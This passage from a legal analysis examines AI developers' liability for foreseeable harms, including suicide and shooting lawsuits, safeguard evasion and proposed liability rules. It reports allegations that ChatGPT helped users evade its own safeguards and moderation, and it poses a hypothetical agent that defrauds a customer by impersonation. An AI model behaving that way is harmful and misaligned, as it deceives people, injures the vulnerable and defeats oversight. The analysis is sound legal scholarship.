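Harm to vulnerable users may be foreseeable because such users are common, in which case claimants don't need the eggshell-skull rule to show it. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had guarded a trench well enough to protect sighted people, but a blind man fell in. About one Londoner in 500 was blind, and the House of Lords held that the board should have expected blind people to use the pavement. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or one in 670, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week. A developer that knows this has to design reasonable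 precautions for such users from the start.

One of the new California suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law says he was healthy and alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His family does not have to account for an earlier illness. But OpenAI could argue that it had less warning, since a teenager discussing philosophy is less alarming than one talking about suicide. What the chatbot said, and whether it kept bringing up death on its own, will probably matter more than the subject of the conversations.

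### Two shootings and the duty to warn

The suits over shootings also claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone to what a user was planning. A woman who sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

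OpenAI can less easily deny knowledge in the Canadian case. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence, and that staff debated telling the police but decided against it. She later opened a second account. Survivors allege that OpenAI knew she was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

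On December 7 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss these suits, arguing that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". That duty comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that therapists may have to protect a person their patient threatens to kill. The comparison favors OpenAI because ordinarily nobody has to protect strangers from someone else's crime, and because a therapist knows a patient far better than a company knows an account holder. It is unclear from the reports whether the shooter had named anyone.

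Foreseeability alone would not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police. Suppose staff review 1,000 accounts a month for violent scenarios and one of the users goes on to hurt someone. Reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or joking. Reporting only the users whom trained reviewers consider dangerous would send the police to far fewer of those people, which is why the alleged staff recommendation is so important. If staff did make it, OpenAI's own reviewers may have already picked this user out.

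The argument about a duty to warn also does not address part of the claim. If ChatGPT encouraged the attack, the plaintiffs can complain of what OpenAI's product did as well as what its staff failed to do. OpenAI disputes that allegation, saying that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Most of the conversations have been under seal, but on December 3 a judge refused to keep them all sealed, so outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims.

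OpenAI has separately argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, as Proctor (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, and moving them could affect the result. In *Rankin's Garage v J.J.* (2018), teenagers took an unlocked car from a garage in Ontario and crashed it, and one of them suffered a serious brain injury. Canada's Supreme Court held that the garage owed him no duty. Theft may have been foreseeable, but the evidence did not show that the garage should have expected a thief to drive dangerously. OpenAI could argue that a company may similarly expect users to write about violence without expecting them to commit it. The plaintiffs would answer that the garage knew nothing about the thieves, while OpenAI's staff had read what this user wrote.

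British Columbia also bars courts from treating an apology as evidence of fault. That would probably exclude a letter in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The plaintiffs could still prove the staff's debate with other evidence.

### Users who get around safeguards

A developer may also argue that a user defeated its safeguards. In its *Raine* court filing, OpenAI blames the boy's own "misuse" of ChatGPT and points out that its terms forbid users to bypass protective measures.

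*Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) is a helpful precedent for developers. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker injured his hand by reaching through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the machine's design, even if it could have foreseen the change, because the factory had deliberately bypassed a safety feature. In 1998 the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn of the dangers of such changes.

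The comparison is weaker when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The maker of a molding machine loses control of it at the sale, but the developer can see repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, and can close the gap or suspend the user. People constantly try to defeat chatbots' safeguards, and developers pay red-teamers to find out how. A developer can hardly call such an attempt unforeseeable unless the technique was new, and even then only the way the harm came about would be unforeseeable.

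Persistence matters as well. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that a user gets past it at least once in 1,800 attempts is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,800</sup> ≈ 0.83.

A safeguard that works 99.9% of the time may be adequate against a curious user but not against one who keeps trying to get past it. The easier precaution may be to respond to the number of attempts. Ramakrishnan also notes that safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, so a user might get past them without meaning to.

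Sometimes the chatbot allegedly helped the user evade its safeguards. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT suggested a pretext under which it would answer him. Bot Mutiny relays a report by Mother Jones that ChatGPT gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. If these accounts are accurate, a developer would struggle to treat the user's evasion as an independent act, because its own product had suggested how to do it.

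With an open model, the manufacturer's argument in *Robinson* fits better, because the developer cannot repair or monitor copies on other people's computers. But the developer knows this before release, and knows that people can remove the safeguards cheaply. A claimant would therefore focus on the decision to release the model openly. The developer could defend that decision by pointing to its benefits, including making independent safety research possible.

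### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use.

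Under this definition, a company cannot make misuse unforeseeable by forbidding it. The company's instructions and advertising help determine the intended purpose, so banning a use may turn it into misuse. But the company still has to consider that misuse if people will predictably do it anyway. An argument like OpenAI's about its terms of use would therefore not excuse a company from assessing the risk. The definition also covers deliberate evasion, at least where it is common enough to predict.

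Unlike negligence law, the act requires a provider to look for foreseeable misuse before anyone is hurt, and a regulator can act even if nobody ever is. But the act does not itself compensate victims, and a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a different obligation, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. One user's suicide would hardly qualify, though a pattern of suicides across millions of users might.

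A European family seeking compensation would probably turn to the new product liability directive. Courts applying it must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the preamble, includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behavior of children. A 15-year-old who ignores an age limit and confides in a chatbot is behaving as many 15-year-olds do. An adult who spends weeks defeating one safeguard after another may be just as predictable, but a court could more easily find that conduct unreasonable.

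## Proposals for where to draw the line

Legal scholars have proposed several rules for how much a developer should have to foresee. An example adapted from Ramakrishnan makes them easier to compare. The owner of an online furniture shop tells an agent to keep the shop profitable. In a bad month, the agent finds a review in which a retired teacher mentions her new kitchen. It poses as the kitchen company and bills her for a final payment of $4,000, which she pays. Nobody told the agent to cheat anyone. By the time she discovers the fraud, the shop is bankrupt, so she sues the agent's developer.

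Her loss is purely financial, so her negligence claim might fail even if the developer should have foreseen the fraud. Only some of the proposals deal with that problem.

### Foresight of the general risk

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts interpret foreseeability broadly when deciding proximate cause. A developer would be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. Herbosch proposes a similar rule, based on whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

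The teacher would easily pass this test. Anyone who sells an agent that handles money and writes to strangers should expect that it might deceive someone for money. Ramakrishnan considers the risk of fraud readily foreseeable because frontier models have already deceived people in tests, including one set in a simulated company where nobody had told them to. California's SB 53 also mentions "theft by false pretense" in its definition of catastrophic risk. The review and the kitchen company are only details of how the agent carried out the fraud.

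The rule sets no limit on how broadly the risk may be described, and a description as broad as "agents do harm" would make every accident foreseeable. In *Jolley*, the case of the rotten boat, Lord Hoffmann tied the description to the risk the defendant should have acted on, and Weil and Herbosch could adopt that limit. The rule would then be close to existing English law, but it would change more in American states whose courts consider the particulars of the accident.

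Rane would ask whether each company or person involved behaved responsibly, given what they knew about the system's tendencies. This would make the developer's test results central and leave less room to argue about descriptions. But Rane's question is nearly the same as the question of breach, so it would not help a court decide which consequences of careless behavior are too remote.

### Broad categories at the duty stage

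Abungu would change only how judges decide duty, and the change would depend on what each state does now. Oregon's courts effectively presume that harm was foreseeable, and he would not change that. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let policy reasons override it. He would accept such reasons only in extraordinary cases, such as a serious threat to national security. New York's courts examine the facts closely, and he would have them ask much more broadly whether the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent caused a personal injury. If it did, the developer would owe a duty. Juries would still examine the facts when they decide breach and proximate cause.

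This rule would not help the teacher, since she lost only money. Suppose instead that the agent had sold her a recalled gas heater as new, and the heater had poisoned her with carbon monoxide. A New York judge might currently ask whether anyone could have foreseen that an agent would lie about a recall. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would find a duty because the agent's misbehavior had injured her, and the developer would have to defend the care it took.

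Abungu considers an objection by the law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating. They think it is unreasonable to impose duties without regard to foreseeability, and they doubt that such duties prevent accidents, since people cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that his rule only postpones the question of foreseeability to the analysis of breach and proximate cause. He adds that developers who cannot foresee a particular accident can still take general precautions, such as building more transparent models or, more realistically, limiting what an agent may do without approval.

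A more practical weakness is that the rule establishes that the developer owed the injured teacher a duty but does not help her prove that the developer was careless. To prove carelessness, she needs the developer's records and an expert who can explain them.

### Plain malfunctions

Ramakrishnan's proposal addresses both the difficulty of proof and the exclusion of purely financial loss. Under that exclusion, he says, the developer of a fraudulent agent owes nothing to people who lose money because of it, just as the owner of an escaped parrot owes nothing to a stranger who loses money buying shares on the parrot's advice.

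Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it. He limits the duty this way because a general duty to prevent financial loss would solve the teacher's problem but go much too far. Even a duty not to enable fraud would let victims sue anyone who had taught a fraudster to program. He argues that a developer has a special responsibility for an agent because it made the agent, including its tendency to do wrong. Many developers have also promised governments to guard against such behavior.

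The closest precedent he offers is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster, emphasizing that the bank knew or should have known of the risk. A developer whose tests had shown an agent deceiving customers would be in much the same position as the bank, so foreseeability still matters under the new duty.

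Ramakrishnan would make carelessness easier to prove by adapting *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that usually results from it. Once the teacher proved that the agent had sent the false bill, the jury could find the developer careless without more evidence, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. Courts could also apply the rule when a model violates a clear expectation of safety, even if no human crime resembles what it did.

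The inference is sound only if such frauds usually result from carelessness. Suppose careful developers' agents commit one fraud in every 10 million tasks and careless developers' agents commit ten. If careless developers' agents perform half of all tasks, they commit about 91% of the frauds. If they perform only 5% of the tasks, they commit about 34%, and a jury that always inferred carelessness from fraud would usually be wrong. Nobody has measured these rates for real developers.

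Ramakrishnan can reply that the developer has the test records and can use them to rebut the inference, while the teacher may struggle to find an expert without ties to the industry. That is a good reason to let the teacher's case reach the jury, but a weaker reason to make the developer prove it was not at fault, at least until someone knows how often agents from careful developers commit fraud.

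Making claims easier to prove could also lead claimants to uncover less about how developers work. Ramakrishnan thinks claimants will keep investigating, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. He also objects to making someone with a good claim spend more to prove it just to inform the public.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes, no matter how careful the developer was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities that already carry strict liability. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence law fails when a model does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing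 such a model may itself be careless.

Strict liability does not require fault, but foreseeability still matters. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and is not in common use. Foreseeability may also limit which harms the developer pays for. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their kittens. Washington's supreme court refused to hold the blasting company strictly liable, because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous. If a court classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because of cyberattacks and biological weapons, it could likewise refuse to hold the developer strictly liable for a false kitchen bill. The teacher would lose anyway, because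 she suffered no physical harm.

Legislatures can go further than courts. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a bill then pending in Rhode Island that would make developers liable when a model injures a non-user through conduct that would be negligent or intentional if a human did it. The bill would also presume that the model had the mental state the law requires, unless the developer rebuts the presumption. This suits the teacher's case because fraud requires an intention to deceive, though the bill would apply only if "injury" includes losing money.

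In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill classifies frontier models as products. It applies to harmful outputs "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person", and does not let developers use the model's unexpected behavior as a defense.

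The bill still doesn't impose pure strict liability. The teacher would have to prove that the model was defective, and the court would consider how well the developer had tested it and guarded against foreseeable misuse. If she argued that the developer should have warned people about fraud, she would have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the risk. The bill doesn't define "harm", so a state's usual rule against claims for purely financial loss might bar her claim.

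Foreseeability also matters when someone else has modified the model. A developer avoids liability as the manufacturer if it proves that another party's modification caused the harm and changed the model in a way "not reasonably foreseeable" at release or at the last update. Routine fine-tuning does not count as such a change. If the furniture shop had fine-tuned the agent on pushy sales scripts and this had made it dishonest, the developer would probably remain liable for any defect. A court might not consider that fine-tuning routine, but research on emergent misalignment has made such side effects easier to foresee.

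Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. In one of his examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If the original developer had to pay, it might stop supplying models to universities. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should subsidize useful AI development. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy does not remove a developer's reason to make its model refuse a particular request. Only a subsidy for answering such requests would, and it is hard to imagine a government administering one.

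### The narrow view

Some people in the industry would limit liability much more. In a 2024 post cited by Ramakrishnan, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argues that liability should attach to specific applications rather than to the models underneath them. A moderate version would hold a developer responsible only for harm it had specific reason to expect in the uses it designed the model for. Unless tests or complaints had shown its agents sending false bills, the developer would owe the teacher nothing, and she could seek compensation only from the bankrupt shop.

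The argument for this view starts from the number of uses a general-purpose model has. The maker of a self-driving car has to consider dangers on the road, but the developer of a frontier model would have to consider dangers in shops, hospitals, schools and almost everywhere else. If each foreseeable danger could lead to liability, insurers would struggle to price the risk. American courts have taken this worry seriously in other industries. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's supreme court refused to hold manufacturers of non-defective parts liable for dangers in other companies' products used with those parts, partly because it doubted that the manufacturers could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards".

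Developers might also make their models too cautious. Suppose agents send 20 million genuine bills a month and 10 fraudulent ones for $4,000 each. If customers had to check every bill before it went out, at $1 per bill, they would spend $20 million a month to prevent $40,000 of fraud.

Negligence law does not require $20 million of checks to prevent $40,000 of fraud, even when the fraud is foreseeable. It might require a cheaper precaution. If only 20,000 of the bills go to people who have never bought anything from the shop, checking those would cost $20,000 and could prevent nearly all the fraud. Supporters of the narrow view therefore exaggerate the effect of broad foreseeability, because the developer can still argue that it did not breach its duty of care. The worry is more serious under strict liability, because the developer would save $40,000 by requiring all the checks, while its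 customers would pay the $20 million.

In an AI Frontiers article, the lawyer Kevin Frazier argues that relying heavily on tort law is premature while social norms around AI are unsettled and the technology is poorly understood, and that judges without technical expertise could shape its development in unintended ways. He would rather have Congress set uniform rules. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that blocking state law before Congress acts could leave a regulatory vacuum. The teacher who has already lost $4,000 would then have to wait for Congress.

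### Judging after the accident

Under all these rules except the purest strict liability, somebody who knows about the accident must judge how things looked before it, and people are bad at this. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24% said it should. Other participants saw similar evidence but learned that the city had gone without the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of these, 57% found the city negligent. Warning some participants about hindsight made no significant difference. Later experiments found the same bias in judges.

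In that experiment, a city that made the choice most people would have approved beforehand was still more likely than not to be blamed. A developer that decided not to check bills could be in the same position if a fraud followed.

Hindsight may distort a narrow rule more than a broad one. Under a broad rule, jurors decide whether an agent might deceive someone for money. The answer was already yes before the fraud, so hindsight can hardly change it. A narrow rule has them decide whether the developer should have expected its agent to impersonate a kitchen company. The right answer is no, but a juror who has just heard how it happened may find the impersonation obvious. A narrow rule could therefore protect developers less than its supporters expect.

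Hindsight bias affects judgments of breach under any negligence rule. It makes the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's proposal risky for careful developers, because they would have to prove that they had been careful, and the people judging them would already know that their precautions had failed. Judges could dismiss weak claims early, as Ramakrishnan suggests, but they are prone to hindsight bias too.

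### Incentives when the harm could bankrupt the developer

*How Should AI Liability Work* describes supporters' hope that liability will create a "race to the top" for safety. For small losses like the teacher's, strict liability may do this better than negligence, because a developer that pays for every fraud has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

The comparison changes when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion of assets, a model that might cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety programs. The last three columns show what each program would cost the company on average, in millions of dollars, including the price of the program and the risk of losing all its assets.

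| Program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced program is enough | Negligence, if only the comprehensive program is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic program, because it can lose at most $5 billion. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced program if courts accepted that as reasonable care, since it would then owe nothing after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives better incentives in such cases.

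However, that conclusion has a limit. By his figures, the comprehensive program costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so under Learned Hand's formula a court should require it. But if courts did, the company would go back to the basic program, because risking bankruptcy would be cheaper than complying.

Weil's abstract mentions compulsory liability insurance, which could help. If an insurer covered the whole $200 billion and charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $2 billion with the basic program, $1 billion with the advanced and $200 million with the comprehensive, so the company would choose the comprehensive program. But some insurer would have to be able to pay $200 billion and estimate the chance of a catastrophe nobody has seen, so much of the work of foreseeing the harm would pass from the court to the insurer.

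### The developer that did everything right

Suppose the developer ran the agent in 100,000 simulated shops, found no fraud, limited what the agent could spend, and watched for complaints. If that was reasonable care, the developer owes the teacher nothing under negligence law. This seems fair to the developer but less fair to the teacher, who was also careful and gained nothing from the agent. An English judge gave the argument for her side in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack. He reasoned that if using a dangerous machine is profitable, its owner should pay for the damage out of the profits.

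A developer with 2 million customers could recover the teacher's $4,000 by charging each of them a fifth of a cent. Small losses like this are easy to spread, and making the developer pay them is hardly a serious injustice. Strict liability also does less harm to a careful developer's reputation, since a court can order it to pay without finding it careless. Under the malfunction rule, a jury might infer negligence from the fraud alone, even if the developer had tested in good faith.

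Several of these disagreements concern facts that researchers could investigate. The malfunction rule depends on how often careful developers' agents commit fraud, which nobody yet knows. Other open questions are whether insurers can price the risks of a general-purpose model, how many useful requests liability would make models refuse, and how many sound claims judges in states like New York would dismiss at the duty stage. Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether existing law lets a court call the release of an unpredictable model negligent.

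Other disagreements concern values, and better evidence would not settle them. Abungu limits his rule to personal injury because he thinks the law should protect people's bodies more strongly than their money, while Ramakrishnan would extend the law of negligence to some financial losses. Supporters of strict liability and supporters of negligence could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the teacher or the developer should bear a loss that reasonable care would not have prevented. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may sometimes reject an injured person's claim to preserve a technology's benefits for everyone else. Someone who thinks those who benefit should compensate the injured will not accept that, however large the benefits.
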